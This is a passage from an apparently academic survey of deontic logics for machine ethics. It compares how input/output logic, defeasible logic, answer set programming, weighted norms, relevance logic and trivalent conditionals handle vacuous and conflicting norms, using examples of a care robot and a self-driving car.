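Kalinowski disagreed, pointing out that ordinary people treat moral and legal norms as true. They say it is true that slander is prohibited, and would say so even if a legislature had decided otherwise. Hansen replied that this confuses truth with validity, where a norm is valid if a society recognises it. Robot designers don't need to settle the dispute, because it is true that they gave the robot the fallen-user rule whether or not the rule itself can be true.

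Unwanted norms can still be derived even if norms have no truth values. Jørgensen endorsed Walter Dubislav's trick for inferring one command from another, which is to describe the state of affairs that the first command demands, infer another description from it, and turn that description into a command. For example, the command "Don't let the user fall!" gives the description "the user does not fall", which implies the material conditional "if the user falls, the robot plays music". The corresponding command is "If the user falls, play music!", so the trick has the same defect as the wide-scope formula.

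David Makinson complained in 1999 that deontic logicians still treated norms as true or false, although philosophers widely accept that they are neither. For example, logicians put "not" in front of norms, as in the formula ¬(f → Om) that led to a false alarm. *A Fundamental Problem of Deontic Logic* (van der Torre and Hansen, 2008) quotes Makinson's challenge to explain "how deontic logic is possible on a positivistic philosophy of norms". Its answer distinguishes norms from reports about norms and gives truth values only to the reports.

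### Input/output logic

Input/output logic applies this distinction by writing a conditional norm as an ordered pair of a condition and a content (Makinson and van der Torre, 2007, *What is Input/Output Logic?*). The fallen-user rule becomes (f, c). The pair is not a formula, so an engineer can't negate it or put it inside another formula. To reject the music rule, the engineer leaves (f, m) off the list of norms, which implies nothing about whether anyone has fallen.

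The simplest version of the logic finds the robot's duties in three steps:

1. Take the facts and everything that follows from them in classical logic.
2. Find every pair whose condition is among the results, and collect its content.
3. Add everything that follows from the collected contents.

If G is the list of pairs, A the set of facts and Cn(A) everything that follows from A, the result is Cn(G(Cn(A))).

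Suppose the only fact is that the user has not fallen. The condition f doesn't follow from this, so the rule produces nothing, and the only "duties" left are logical truths. The material conditional f → m follows from ¬f, so it appears in step 1, but it creates no duty because step 2 uses only the pairs on the list. If the user falls, f is among the facts and the robot ought to call for help.

We can now answer the three questions about a norm separately. The rule exists if it is on the list, it is in force if the facts imply its condition, and the robot has complied if it has done what the rule requires. Having no smoke alarm in the flat doesn't create norms about smoke alarms. To find out what the robot ought to do if an alarm sounded, a designer must first remove the fact that there is no alarm and then enter "the alarm sounds" as the input. Keeping that fact would make the input contradictory,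 and a contradictory input implies every condition and so sets off every rule on the list.

The rules also can't be applied in reverse. *The Input/Output Logic Framework* (Hansen and van der Torre, 2008) shows with a small example that a pair (a, x) and the input "not x" do not yield "not a". We therefore can't infer whether the user has fallen from the fact that the robot is not calling.

Some norms do follow from others. If the robot ought to call after a fall, it ought to call after a fall when it is raining, without the extra premise that the ranking of worlds required. But strengthening the condition this way causes trouble with exceptions. If we add the rule that the robot ought not to call when a nurse is present, a fall with a nurse in the room triggers both rules. The robot then ought to call and ought not to call, and by step 3 it ought to do everything. *A Reduction of Input/Output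 Logics to SAT* (2025), which studies how to compute all the duties in force, notes that the basic versions of the logic can't handle conflicting norms consistently.

### Stronger versions, and how the material conditional returns

Makinson and van der Torre offer two ways to strengthen the logic. One is to reason by cases. If the robot ought to call when the user falls in the hall, and also when the user falls in the bathroom, then it ought to call when it knows only that the user has fallen in one of the two. The other is to reuse duties as inputs. If the robot ought to visit the user, and ought to bring water if it visits, then it ought to bring water.

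Reuse is riskier than it looks. Suppose the robot has two rules:

- If the user has fallen, call for help.
- If the user has not fallen, lock the front door.

The user is in the armchair and the door is still unlocked. Under the second rule, the robot ought to lock the door, so "the door is locked" is added to the inputs. This contradicts the input that the door is unlocked, and a contradiction implies everything, including that the user has fallen. It follows that the robot ought to call for help because it hasn't locked the door yet.

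If reasoning by cases is also allowed, the robot doesn't need to know whether the user has fallen. If the user has fallen, it ought to call, and if the user has not fallen, it ought to call for the reason just given. An unlocked door is therefore enough to create a duty to call for help. Van der Torre and Hansen call this "ghostly contraposition" and conclude that we seem to have to choose between reasoning by cases and reuse.

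Makinson and van der Torre show that if we combine reasoning by cases with the assumption that every fact is also an output, the output is exactly what follows in classical logic from the facts and the rules written as material conditionals. Writing norms as pairs therefore helps only if the logic that processes them is weak enough.

### Cutting back the rules

Makinson and van der Torre deal with exceptions and violations by cutting back the list of rules. They look for the largest sets of rules whose output is consistent with the facts, and use only those. The simplest alternative would be to stop strengthening conditions altogether, but they think this is "too heavy-handed", since strengthening is often justified.

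Suppose you have broken the promise in the earlier example. Without the restriction, the output is that you ought to keep the promise and apologise, which is the pragmatic oddity. But a duty to keep the promise is inconsistent with the fact that you have broken it, so we set aside the rule that creates that duty and keep the two rules about apologising. The only duty left is to apologise, and this result passes all four tests.

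However, the method treats the facts as unalterable. If one of the inputs is that the front door is unlocked, the method drops the rule to lock it, just when the robot needs that rule. Makinson and van der Torre suggest perhaps not cutting back the rules when the fact can still change. A robot's inputs should then include the missed eight o'clock delivery but not the unlocked door.

The results also depend on how the designers word the rules. Makinson and van der Torre discuss a cottage that ought to have neither a fence nor a dog, but ought to have a fence and a warning sign if it has a dog. The cottage does have a dog. If the first norm is written as a single rule, the method drops it, and there ought to be a fence and a sign. Splitting that norm into "no fence" and "no dog" doesn't change what it demands, but there are then two largest sets of rules. There ought to be no fence under one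 of them, and a fence and a sign under the other.

The case with the nurse also produces two sets, one containing the rule to call and the other the rule not to call. Each is consistent with the facts, and nothing in the method favours the exception.

In *Normative implications*, De Domenico, Farjami and colleagues (2025) approach exceptions through the background conditions that people usually leave unstated. In their example, citizens must pay taxes, but only if they earn more than a minimum. They develop an algebra of input/output logic with an operation that takes a condition and a duty and gives the weakest side condition under which the condition creates the duty. For citizens and taxes, earning more than the minimum is enough to satisfy it. For the fallen-user rule, being alone might be enough.

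But the algebra assumes that a contradictory condition creates every duty, and this brings back vacuous truth. "The user has fallen" and "the user has not fallen" contradict each other, so together they create a duty to play music. "The user has not fallen" therefore counts as a side condition under which a fall creates this duty. When the user has not fallen, a robot that checks whether the side condition for the music rule holds will find that it does. The robot should instead check whether a fall by itself creates the duty.

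### Priorities and defeaters

Defeasible deontic logic lets designers state which rule wins. *Stable Normative Explanations* (2023) describes the underlying defeasible logic, in which a theory consists of facts, rules and a superiority relation between rules. There are three kinds of rules:

- **Strict rules** have conclusions that hold whenever their conditions do.
- **Defeasible rules** have conclusions that normally hold, unless there is evidence to the contrary.
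- **Defeaters** can block a conclusion but can't establish one.

To add the nurse exception, the designers write two defeasible rules: the robot ought to call if the user has fallen, and it ought not to call if the user has fallen and a nurse is present. They leave the first, more general rule unchanged and declare the second superior to it. If the user falls when no nurse is present, only the first rule applies, so the robot ought to call. If the user falls when a nurse is present, both rules apply and the second overrides the first, so the robot ought not to call.

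If the designers forget to say which rule is superior, the two rules block each other and the robot has no duty either way. That is better than a contradiction from which every duty follows. But a robot with no duty to call may do nothing, which could be the wrong choice in an emergency.

Defeaters are useful when somebody waives a duty. In the curtain example, recording "no duty to open the curtains" as a fact led the robot to conclude that the user was undressed. A designer can instead write a defeater that applies when a nurse says the robot need not open the curtains. The defeater blocks the duty without forbidding the robot from opening them, and it implies nothing about whether the user is dressed.

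*Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (2022) uses a deontic version of this logic that separates regulative rules, which create duties, from constitutive rules, which define what counts as what. A constitutive rule for the care robot might count lying on the floor as having fallen. The theorem prover SPINdle labels each possible conclusion of such a theory as provable or not provable, with separate labels for facts and duties. It therefore distinguishes failing to prove a duty to call from proving a duty not to call.

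### Answer set programming

Many programmers write rules with exceptions in answer set programming, which Troquard and colleagues also used for the curtain rule. In this notation, the fallen-user rule could be:

duty_to_call ← fallen, not nurse

Here "not nurse" means the program can't derive that a nurse is present. An answer set is a set of statements that the program can derive from its facts and rules, with each "not" checked against that same set. If the only fact is that the user has fallen, the answer set contains the fall and the duty to call. If we add the fact that a nurse is present, the rule no longer applies and the duty disappears, which could not happen in classical logic.

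The program applies the rule only from its conditions to its conclusion. If the only fact it is given is that there is no duty to call, its answer set contains only that fact. With a material conditional, the same fact would imply that the user has not fallen or that a nurse is present. But if the program has the facts that the user has fallen and that there is no duty to call, and has no record of a nurse, the rule derives the duty. This contradicts the second fact, so the program has no consistent answer set. To let people waive the duty, the designer should add "not waived" to the rule.

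Answer set programs can also contain constraints, which have no conclusion and only rule out answer sets. *Modeling Deontic Modal Logic in ASP* (2025) represents obligations as constraints and applies the method to contrary-to-duty examples. In one, a query about a warning sign returns the answer that there is a dog and a sign, and that if there is no dog, there is no sign.

However, a constraint can cause a program to infer a fact from the absence of a duty. Suppose a program leaves open whether the user has fallen, and a constraint rules out any answer set that contains a fall but no duty to call. If no rule produces that duty, the constraint eliminates every answer set with a fall, and the program concludes that the user has not fallen. A designer can avoid this inference by writing the norm as a rule whose conclusion is the duty.

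The method is also used outside robotics. Marina De Vos's abstract in *Deontic Logic and Normative Systems* (Maranhão, Peterson and colleagues, 2023) describes InstAL, a language for norms that runs on answer set programming. De Vos used it to check whether business processes comply with parts of the European Union's data protection law.

### Norms as atoms

Engesser and Ciabattoni try to keep the convenience of classical logic without its unwanted norms. Their "lightweight deontic logic", from October 2026, treats O(c|f) as an *atom*, a statement that the logic does not break down into smaller parts. It uses the notation of dyadic obligation but does not rank worlds. The designer decides which atoms are true.

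The only special principle for obligations is factual detachment:

O(A|C) ∧ C → OA

There is a matching principle for prohibitions, with F ("it is forbidden that") in place of O. Everything else is ordinary propositional logic.

The arrow in this principle is a material conditional, but here it is harmless. The conditional norm is one of the premises and never the conclusion, so no fact about the user can prove O(m|f). Several earlier problems disappear as a result:

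- Rejecting the music rule, ¬O(m|f), does not imply that anyone has fallen.
- A car that believes there is no cyclist does not thereby believe every norm about cyclists.
- The safeguard that reports a fault if the robot has a music rule stays silent unless the robot really has one.
- A rule that requires approval from both the nurse and the doctor does not imply that one approval is enough.

Conflicting norms don't break the logic either. If the designers enter both O(c|f) and F(c|f), and the user falls, then calling is both obligatory and forbidden, but it doesn't follow that the robot ought to do everything.

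Only single actions and other atoms can be obligatory. A duty to "mail the letter or burn it" is not a grammatical formula, which removes Ross's paradox. Engesser and Ciabattoni took this restriction partly from Mīmāṃsā, a Sanskrit school of philosophy which held that each command has a single goal. In the promise example, the four sentences are consistent and independent, and they yield a duty to apologise. The pragmatic oddity can't arise, because the logic can't express a duty to do two things together. But you still have separate duties to keep the promise and to apologise.

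One problem remains. Because detachment is a classical principle, we can also use it to derive ¬f from O(c|f) and ¬Oc. If a nurse tells the robot that it has no duty to call, and the robot records this as a fact, it will conclude that the user has not fallen. Defeasible deontic logic avoids this problem, as does answer set programming when the norm is written as a rule with a conclusion.

### Few norms follow from others

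Strengthening a norm's condition is also invalid in this logic. Engesser and Ciabattoni give a model in which p, O(r|p) and Or are all true, but O(r|p ∧ q) is false. So the robot can have a rule to call after a fall without having a rule to call after a fall in the rain.

Besides blocking exceptions, the logic treats O(c|f ∧ n) and O(c|n ∧ f) as different atoms, so neither implies the other, even though "fallen and nurse present" means the same as "nurse present and fallen". If an auditor asks which conditional norms the robot has, the answer depends on the exact wording of the list.

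The robot's duties depend less on wording. If the user falls in the rain, f is true, so O(c|f) still creates the duty to call. So it is better for the auditor to ask what the robot ought to do under supposed facts, ignoring the actual ones, than to ask whether it has a particular norm.

But this also means that a more specific norm doesn't override a general one. Suppose the designers add F(c|f ∧ n), which forbids calling when a nurse is present after a fall. If there is a fall with a nurse in the room, the conditions of both norms are true, so calling is both obligatory and forbidden, and the logic alone does not tell the robot what to do.

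Because this logic is so weak, standard software can handle it. To check whether a set of statements is consistent, a program adds one detachment formula for each conditional norm and passes the result to a solver for propositional logic. Engesser and Ciabattoni prove that this problem is NP-complete, so it is as hard as checking consistency in propositional logic. As with SLEEC rules, no known method is fast in every case.

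### The emergency vehicle and the cyclist

Engesser and Ciabattoni give each norm a positive whole number as its weight, so that an agent can choose between conflicting duties. For each possible action, the agent adds up the weights of the norms that the action would violate, then chooses an action with the lowest total.

In their example, an emergency vehicle is coming up behind a self-driving car. One norm, with weight 1, requires the car to move right if an emergency vehicle approaches. Another, with weight 2, forbids it to move right if there is a cyclist on that side. The possible violations are:

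| | Cost of moving right | Cost of not moving right |
|---|---|---|
| There is a cyclist | 2 | 1 |
| There is no cyclist | 0 | 1 |
| The car is unsure (worst case) | 2 | 1 |

If there is a cyclist, the car should not move right, because ignoring the emergency vehicle is less serious than endangering the cyclist. If there is no cyclist, the car should move right, which violates no norm.

When the car is unsure, it judges each action by the highest cost compatible with its beliefs. Moving right could cost 2, while staying costs 1 either way, so it stays. If there was no cyclist, staying was the wrong choice given the facts, but still the best choice given what the car believed.

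Answer set programming could give the opposite result. Consider a rule that the car moves right if an emergency vehicle approaches and "not cyclist" holds. "Not cyclist" holds whenever the program can't derive that a cyclist is there, so the car would move right even without enough information to rule one out. The programmer can prevent this by requiring positive evidence that the lane is clear.

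The drawback of considering only the worst case is that the car stays even if the chance of a cyclist is one in a thousand. Engesser and Ciabattoni reject averaging over the possibilities because they need not be equally likely. If the car had actual probabilities, it could calculate an expected cost, but the cyclist's weight of 2 would be far too low. The car would move right whenever the chance of a cyclist was below 50%. The 2 records only that the cyclist matters more than the emergency vehicle, not how much more.

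Engesser and Ciabattoni also show how to restate the norms in terms of what the car believes. The first norm now requires the car to move right only if it believes both that an emergency vehicle is coming and that no cyclist is there. The second forbids it to move right unless it can rule out a cyclist. Both norms now have weight 1. If the car is unsure, moving right violates the second norm and staying violates neither, so it stays. Staying is now also the best choice in light of the facts, even if there is no cyclist.

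The disagreement disappears because the new first norm doesn't require an unsure car to make way, so a car that stays no longer violates anything. The two conditions can't both be true, so the designers don't need to rank the norms. But they have avoided ranking them by writing the exception into the first norm by hand, as they would with material conditionals.

When all the norms depend only on the agent's own beliefs in this way, a program can translate the decision into a MaxSAT problem, in which a solver must satisfy some requirements and minimizes the total weight of the others it violates. Engesser and Ciabattoni prove that the translation is correct and efficient, but they have not yet implemented it, so there are no running times to compare with those of the exercise robot's controller.

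### What weights can and can't do

Weights work well for contrary-to-duty norms. If the care robot neither delivers a pill nor alerts the nurse, it violates two norms. Alerting the nurse would reduce the total weight of its violations, whatever the individual weights are.

The results are less satisfactory for exceptions. Engesser and Ciabattoni suggest giving more specific norms higher weights. If the rule to call after a fall has weight 1 and the rule not to call when a nurse is present has weight 2, the robot correctly leaves the call to the nurse. But by their definition it has still violated the general rule, because the rule's condition is true and the robot did not call. A monitor would therefore record a violation even though the robot did what its designers wanted. In defeasible deontic logic, the exception defeats the general duty, so the robot would not have violated it.

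When weights are summed, several minor norms can also outweigh an important one. Suppose that, besides the emergency vehicle, a road sign and a request from the passenger each give the car a duty of weight 1 to move right. Staying then violates three norms with a total weight of 3, while moving towards the cyclist violates one of weight 2, so the car moves right. To prevent this, the designers have to make the weight of the cyclist norm greater than the combined weight of all the norms that could conflict with it, and check this again whenever someone adds a norm. With a superiority relation, they can rank the cyclist norm above each of the others, and it will take priority however many of them apply.

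The designers therefore have to answer a moral question by picking a number, and the logic gives them no way to check whether it is right. Engesser and Ciabattoni acknowledge that their approach is "a sort of utilitarian perspective". Wright (2018), in *Rightful Machines*, rejects this approach to conflicts for self-driving cars. On Wright's Kantian view, when two strict legal duties conflict, we should revise the duties until they are consistent instead of choosing which one to violate. Public institutions should make these revisions, not individuals relying on their own ethical judgement. Wright proposes answer set programming as a practical way to do this. The car's designers would still have to write down every exception, but they would have a legal reason for each one.

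The right numbers can also change with the situation. *Verifiable Machine Ethics in Changing Contexts* (Dennis, Bentzen and colleagues, 2021) attaches a *guard* to each part of a machine's ethical settings. A guard is a formula that must be true for that part to apply. For example, a smart home gives a value of 1 to having the lights off and −10 to poor visibility. At night, when people don't need to see, a guarded setting changes the second value to 0. When a guard is false, its part of the settings has no effect, so it produces no vacuous norms.

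Dennis and colleagues built a smart-home agent that updates its settings before each decision, and tested it with utilitarian and Kantian reasoning. They then used a model checker, a program that examines every possible sequence of contexts, to prove that both versions always try to evacuate the house if they believe there is a fire. Model checking would also help designers choose weights, by finding combinations of circumstances in which minor norms together outweigh a major one. The guards need similar care, because two contexts that can occur together must agree on every value they both set. Dennis and colleagues leave open what the agent should do when they don't.

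## Requiring the condition to be relevant to the duty

A norm stored as an ordered pair or an atom is never vacuously true, but it also loses most of the logic of "if". Relevance logicians change what "if" means but keep it as an ordinary connective, which designers can negate and nest. They think a conditional shouldn't be accepted if its condition has nothing to do with its conclusion. The fact that the user hasn't fallen doesn't make it true that the robot ought to play music if the user falls, because nothing connects the fall with the music. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Relevance Logic* traces this complaint to Hugh MacColl in 1908. Alan Ross Anderson and Nuel Belnap later developed R, the best-known logic that answers it.

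### A condition that the proof really uses

A first test of relevance is whether the two halves of a conditional share any subject matter. In every relevance logic, a conditional can be a theorem only if at least one letter occurs in both halves. However, ¬f → (f → Om), the principle behind the vacuous norms, passes this test because f occurs in both halves. The test also doesn't restrict which norms designers may adopt. The fallen-user rule, f → Oc, can't be a theorem because its halves share no letter, but designers can still add it as a premise.

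Anderson and Belnap's further requirement concerns proofs. To prove "if A, then B", we assume A and derive B, and the derivation must really use A. To check this, they number the assumptions and label each line with the numbers of the assumptions behind it. Here is a classical proof that the music rule follows from the fact that nobody has fallen:

| Line | Formula | Assumptions used | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
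| 1 | ¬f | 1 | The user has not fallen |
| 2 | ¬Om | 2 | Suppose the robot has no duty to play music |
| 3 | ¬f | 1 | Repeat line 1 |
| 4 | ¬Om → ¬f | 1 | We assumed ¬Om and reached ¬f |
| 5 | f → Om | 1 | Contraposition of line 4 |

Line 4 isn't allowed in R, because the proof of line 3 never used assumption 2, ¬Om. The step from line 4 to line 5 would be fine, since R allows contraposition. Anderson and Belnap let us join two lines with "and" only if they have the same label. Otherwise we could join ¬f and ¬Om, then drop ¬Om, and the label on ¬f would include 2.

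Requiring relevance solves several of the earlier problems. Rejecting the music rule, ¬(f → Om), no longer implies that the user has fallen. A rule that requires approval from both the nurse and the doctor no longer implies that one approval is enough. Unlike a counterfactual, a relevant conditional doesn't become true just because its condition and its duty both happen to hold, as when the user falls on bin night.

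The opposed pair still causes trouble if the logic excludes conflicting duties. Given f → Oc and f → O¬c, a fall would imply both that the robot ought to refrain from calling and that it has no such duty. A fall would therefore imply that there was no fall, and in R anything that implies its own negation is false. So a designer who enters both rules still asserts that the user is not on the floor. R does block the reverse step, which infers the two rules from the fact that the user is not on the floor.

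### Anderson's two definitions of "ought"

Anderson also put relevance into the meaning of "ought". Karl Menger had suggested in 1939 that "I command p" means that unless p, something unpleasant will happen, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Mally’s Deontic Logic*. In 1958, Anderson defined obligation in a similar way, with a constant V for "there is a violation":

OA = □(¬A → V)

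The arrow is material, but the box makes the conditional strict, so the robot ought to call if there is a violation in every possible situation where it doesn't call. Without the box, OA would be true whenever A was true, because ¬A → V would then have a false condition. If the robot's battery was flat, it would follow that the battery ought to be flat. Lokhorst (2006), in *Andersonian Deontic Logic, Propositional Quantification, and Mally*, reverses the definition, so that A is obligatory if "the good thing" strictly implies it.

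The box doesn't help when ¬A is impossible. The strict conditional is then vacuously true, so anything unavoidable is obligatory, as in Mott's logic. In 1967, Anderson dropped the box and made the arrow relevant, as Lokhorst (2008), in *Anderson’s Relevant Deontic and Eubouliatic Systems*, explains:

OA = ¬A → V

In R, a contradiction doesn't imply everything, and in particular it doesn't imply a violation. Logical truths are therefore no longer automatically obligatory. Anderson's relevant logic thus avoids the seemingly silly conclusion, an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that it *ought* to be either raining in Ecuador or not raining there.

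But the definition uses the same V for every norm, which creates conflicting duties in the promise example even if "ought" has narrow scope in both conditionals. You ought to keep the promise, so breaking it leads to a violation. If you keep it, you ought not to apologise, so keeping it and apologising also leads to a violation. Apologising therefore leads to a violation whether or not you keep the promise, so by Anderson's definition you ought not to apologise. This holds even after you have broken the promise, when you also have a duty to apologise. Similarly, the care robot that missed the eight o'clock pill would have both a duty to alert the nurse and a duty not to alert the nurse.

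### Repairing Mally's system

The earliest formal system of deontic logic shows how much damage vacuous truth can do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mally’s Deontic Logic* (revised January 2026) describes the axioms that Ernst Mally published in 1926. Mally wrote !A for "A ought to be the case", and defined "A requires B" as the material conditional A → !B. Three of the axioms matter here:

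- If A requires B, and B implies C, then A requires C.
- Something is unconditionally obligatory.
- What is unconditionally obligatory does not require its own negation.

In 1939 Menger proved from Mally's axioms that A and !A are equivalent. This means that something ought to be the case if and only if it is the case, so no robot could violate a duty under these axioms.

The proof that whatever ought to be the case is the case depends on vacuous truth. Suppose A ought to be the case but is false. Then "if A, the unconditionally forbidden happens" is vacuously true. By the first axiom, the unconditionally forbidden also ought to happen, which the third axiom rules out. So A can't be false. The proof of the converse depends on the fact that a material conditional is true whenever its consequent is true. If A is true, whatever is unconditionally obligatory implies A, so A ought to be the case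 too.

Dagfinn Føllesdal and Risto Hilpinen suggested that strict implication would suit Mally's principles better. But Menger's equivalence remains provable even in a very weak logic of strict implication. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that neither direction of the equivalence is provable with R as the underlying logic. The evidence is a table with six truth values, found by the computer program MaGIC, in which all the axioms hold and both directions fail. In *Ernst Mally's Deontik (1926)*, Lokhorst (1999) therefore blamed the strangeness of the system more on the classical propositional calculus than on Mally's informal principles.

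The repair removes 23 of Mally's 36 numbered theorems. Mally had found 11 of those 23 unsurprising, including "A requires A", which by his definition means that if A is the case, it ought to be.

Mally's first axiom remains when the conditional is made relevant, and relevance does little to make it more plausible. In the encyclopedia's example, a court ought to jail John if he has stolen, and John is so ill that he will die if he goes to jail. The axiom then implies that if John has stolen, he ought to die. The encyclopedia raises this against the material conditional, but a relevant conditional seems no better, because John's illness does connect jail with death. Lokhorst finds a similar fault in Anderson's 1967 system, which implies that everything that is the case ought to be permitted. If there is slavery, for instance, it is forbidden to forbid slavery. Lokhorst's remedy lets a duty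 to do A create a duty to do B only when "if A, then B" is a theorem, not merely true.

### The promise example with a separate "ought"

*Relevant Deontic Logic Reconsidered* (Standefer, 2026) adopts this restriction and treats "ought" as a basic operator instead of defining it through violations. In this logic, duties combine, so that Oc and Om imply O(c ∧ m), and nothing is both obligatory and forbidden. Standefer leaves out the principle that logical truths are obligatory.

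With R as the underlying logic, the promise example comes out as follows:

| Scope of sentences 2 and 3 | Consistent? | Independent? | Duty to apologise? | Avoids the oddity? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| both narrow | yes | yes | yes | no |
| both wide | yes | yes | no, the opposite | yes |
| wide, narrow | no | yes | yes, and its opposite | no |

Every row now passes the independence test, because breaking the promise no longer implies the norm about keeping it, and the duty to keep it no longer implies the norm about breaking it. For the same reason, a ban on stealing no longer implies that stealing commits us to adultery. The narrow-scope version does as well as the strict and counterfactual conditionals, without depending on a range of situations or on which ones are closest.

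Chisholm's own combination, in the last row, becomes consistent if we weaken R. Standefer's example is a basic relevance logic called B, which lacks the principle (p ∧ (p → q)) → q. Without it, the duty to keep the promise and the wide-scope norm don't yield a duty not to apologise. But a robot relies on the same principle to get from a fall and the fallen-user rule to a duty to call. Under Standefer's definition of a theory, a knowledge base built on B can contain the fall and the rule without containing the duty to call, so the designer would have to add factual detachment separately.

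Lou Goble argued in 1999 that relevance logic makes it safe to drop the principle that nothing is both obligatory and forbidden. Standefer replies that it is also safe to keep it. If the principle is kept and a robot ought to call and ought not to call, its knowledge base contains a contradiction, but in R it doesn't follow that the robot ought to do everything. The robot still needs another way to decide which duty to obey.

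### What the designer gives up

Another proof derives the music rule from the fact that the user has not fallen. If the user has not fallen, then either the user has not fallen or the robot ought to play music. Suppose the user has fallen. By elimination, the robot ought to play music. This proof does use the assumption of a fall, so R has to block the elimination step, called disjunctive syllogism, which infers q from "p or q" and "not p".

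Losing disjunctive syllogism is a serious drawback. As *Relevance (Relevant) Logics* points out, disjunctive syllogism doesn't seem dubious in itself, as the vacuous truths do. Suppose a motion sensor shows that the user is in the hall or the bathroom, and a camera shows that the user is not in the hall. In R, the robot can't conclude that the user is in the bathroom. Formally, the inference fails because R's models include "worlds" where a statement and its negation are both true. In such a world, the user could be both in the hall and not in the hall, so "hall or bathroom" would be true even with nobody in the bathroom.

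A designer could apply disjunctive syllogism in classical logic and pass only the results to the relevance logic. This should work as long as the sensor reports are consistent. Neil Tennant's Core Logic instead keeps disjunctive syllogism but restricts how one may chain proofs, so a robot could not always rely on conclusions it had drawn in separate steps.

Losing disjunctive syllogism occasionally helps. In the curtain example, a nurse cancelled the robot's duty to open the curtains, and the robot wrongly inferred that the user was undressed. Suppose the rule is "if the user asks and is dressed, the robot ought to open the curtains". Given the request and the absence of a duty, the robot can infer in R only that the user either did not ask or is undressed. Concluding that the user is undressed would require disjunctive syllogism. But if the designer writes "if the user asks, then if the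 user is dressed, the robot ought to open the curtains", the request yields the inner conditional, and contraposition again yields the wrong conclusion. Classical logic treats the two wordings as equivalent, so a designer used to it could easily overlook the difference.

Computation is another difficulty. Alasdair Urquhart proved in 1984 that R is undecidable, so no program can determine for every formula whether R proves it. Classical reasoning about SLEEC rules can be slow, but a program can always finish it. Many weaker relevance logics are decidable, and a particular rule set may be easy even in R, but designers have little software to choose from. One program, MaGIC, searches for small tables of truth values that refute a formula. Finding one can show that a norm does not follow from the rules, but failing to find one doesn't prove that it does.

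Exceptions also remain a problem, because R allows designers to strengthen the condition. "The user has fallen and a nurse is present" implies "the user has fallen", so by the fallen-user rule it also implies that the robot ought to call. The proof uses the condition, even though the part about the nurse contributes nothing. Lokhorst gives an example from Anderson's logic of safety, in which something is safe if it implies the good thing. In that logic, if drinking a glass of water is safe for John, then so is drinking the water and setting off a bomb as well.

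So, as with material conditionals, a rule against calling when a nurse is present conflicts with the fallen-user rule unless the designers rank the rules or write in the exception.

### The condition as the agent's reason

In *Toward Non-Intuition-Based Machine Ethics* (2018), Hooker and Kim ask for a closer connection between condition and action. They hold that people always act for reasons, so every action comes with a conditional plan, written C ⇒ A, which means that the agent takes C as sufficient reason to do A. For a robot, the agent is the human programmer, who may give the machine only rules that are ethical for the programmer to adopt.

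Every part of the condition has to be necessary, and the condition has to be as general as the agent's reasoning allows. If C ⇒ A is one of the agent's plans, then no plan for A with a stronger condition than C is. So if a fall is the whole reason to call for help, "if the user has fallen and it is raining, call for help" is not one of the agent's plans, although R would derive the corresponding norm. The condition still has to include any exceptions. An agent who would not call with a nurse present does not regard a fall as sufficient reason, and has to add the nurse's absence to the condition.

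Hooker and Kim need this restriction for an ethical test, which requires that an agent can rationally believe the plan would still work if everyone with the same reasons acted on it. Suppose an ambulance driver uses the siren to reach a meeting with the boss on time. The plan passes the test if it is described this narrowly, because few drivers are ever late for a meeting with their boss in heavy traffic. But the driver would do the same for any important appointment. If all ambulance drivers did that, the city would crack down, so the driver's real plan fails.

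They also use conditions to decide when one plan interferes with another. Suppose you mean to cross the street when no car is coming, and someone pulls you out of the path of a car you haven't noticed. The two plans don't conflict, because their conditions can't both be true. In a medical example, a system notifies a supervisor when a patient who has consented to such reports misses a dose. The patient may lose privileges as a result, but a patient who understood the policy could not rationally have planned to use those privileges in that case.

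Hooker and Kim don't discuss vacuous truth, and they give no truth conditions for ⇒. But their informal explanation concerns what an agent counts as a reason, so it gives no grounds for thinking that a false condition creates a plan.

In the logic of *Formalizing Kantian Ethics* (Olson, 2026), a norm links an action to a purpose instead of a condition, so a surgeon who cuts a willing patient to save a life gets a different verdict from a murderer who uses a knife to get a job. Olson leaves conditions out of the agent's principle because people could tailor them to get the verdict they want, the problem Hooker and Kim's demand for generality addresses. The fallen-user rule would therefore have to become something like "call for help in order to get the user treated".

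The logic tests a principle by supposing that everyone with the same purpose performs the same action, and checking for a contradiction. This supposition contains an ordinary conditional, that if someone has the purpose, they perform the action. In one of Olson's examples, Karli plans to murder a rival candidate, Jan, to get a job and keep it securely. If everyone who wanted a job over someone else murdered that person, Karli would be a target too, and the murder would not make the job secure. But if nobody else wanted the job, the conditional would be vacuously true of everyone else, and the proof would not reach a contradiction. Olson adds the premise that somebody does want to be hired over Karli, reasoning that Karli can never be certain otherwise. The paper doesn't mention vacuous truth, but this premise prevents it from affecting the example.

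Olson's definition of obligation can still connect a duty with the wrong purpose. Under this definition, an action is obligatory for a purpose if omitting it for that purpose is impermissible. Olson proves that Karli may not refuse all help to others for the sake of leisure, and so derives that Karli ought to help someone for the sake of leisure. Karli plausibly has a duty to help, but leisure is not the reason for it.

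## Giving the norm no truth value when its condition fails

Relevance logicians deny that a false condition is enough to make a conditional true. The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti held that a conditional with a false condition has no truth value. In a paper published in 1936, he called "if C, then A" true if C and A are both true, false if C is true and A is false, and "null" if C is false. Later writers often say "void" instead of "null".

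| C | A | Material conditional | De Finetti's conditional |
|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | true | true |
| true | false | false | false |
| false | true | true | void |
| false | false | true | void |

*De Finettian Logics of Indicative Conditionals* (Égré, Rossi and Sprenger, 2019) explains that de Finetti modelled this on betting. Suppose a nurse bets a colleague that if the user falls tonight, the robot will call for help. If the user falls, the nurse wins if the robot calls and loses if it doesn't. If the user doesn't fall, the bet is off and nobody pays.

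When the user hasn't fallen, the fallen-user rule f → Oc and the music rule f → Om are both void. Rejecting a rule doesn't imply that anyone has fallen, because ¬(f → Om) has the same truth table as f → ¬Om, "if the user has fallen, the robot has no duty to play music". But the adopted rule and the rejected one still have the same value, so their values in the actual situation don't show which of them exists.

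### Keeping "if" and "ought" separate

Égré, Rossi and Sprenger, in *Trivalent Semantics for Conditional Obligations*, combine a three-valued "if" with an ordinary one-place "ought". They presented this proposal at DEON 2025, a conference on deontic logic. In their semantics, duties depend on a *context*, which is the set of situations that are possible as far as the agent knows. Each context comes with a set of acceptable situations, and Oc is true if the robot calls for help in all of them. We evaluate f → Oc in a given situation as follows:

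1. If the user has not fallen in that situation, the conditional is void.
2. If the user has fallen, narrow the context to the situations with a fall.
3. Find the acceptable situations for the narrowed context. The conditional is true if the robot calls in all of them, and otherwise false.

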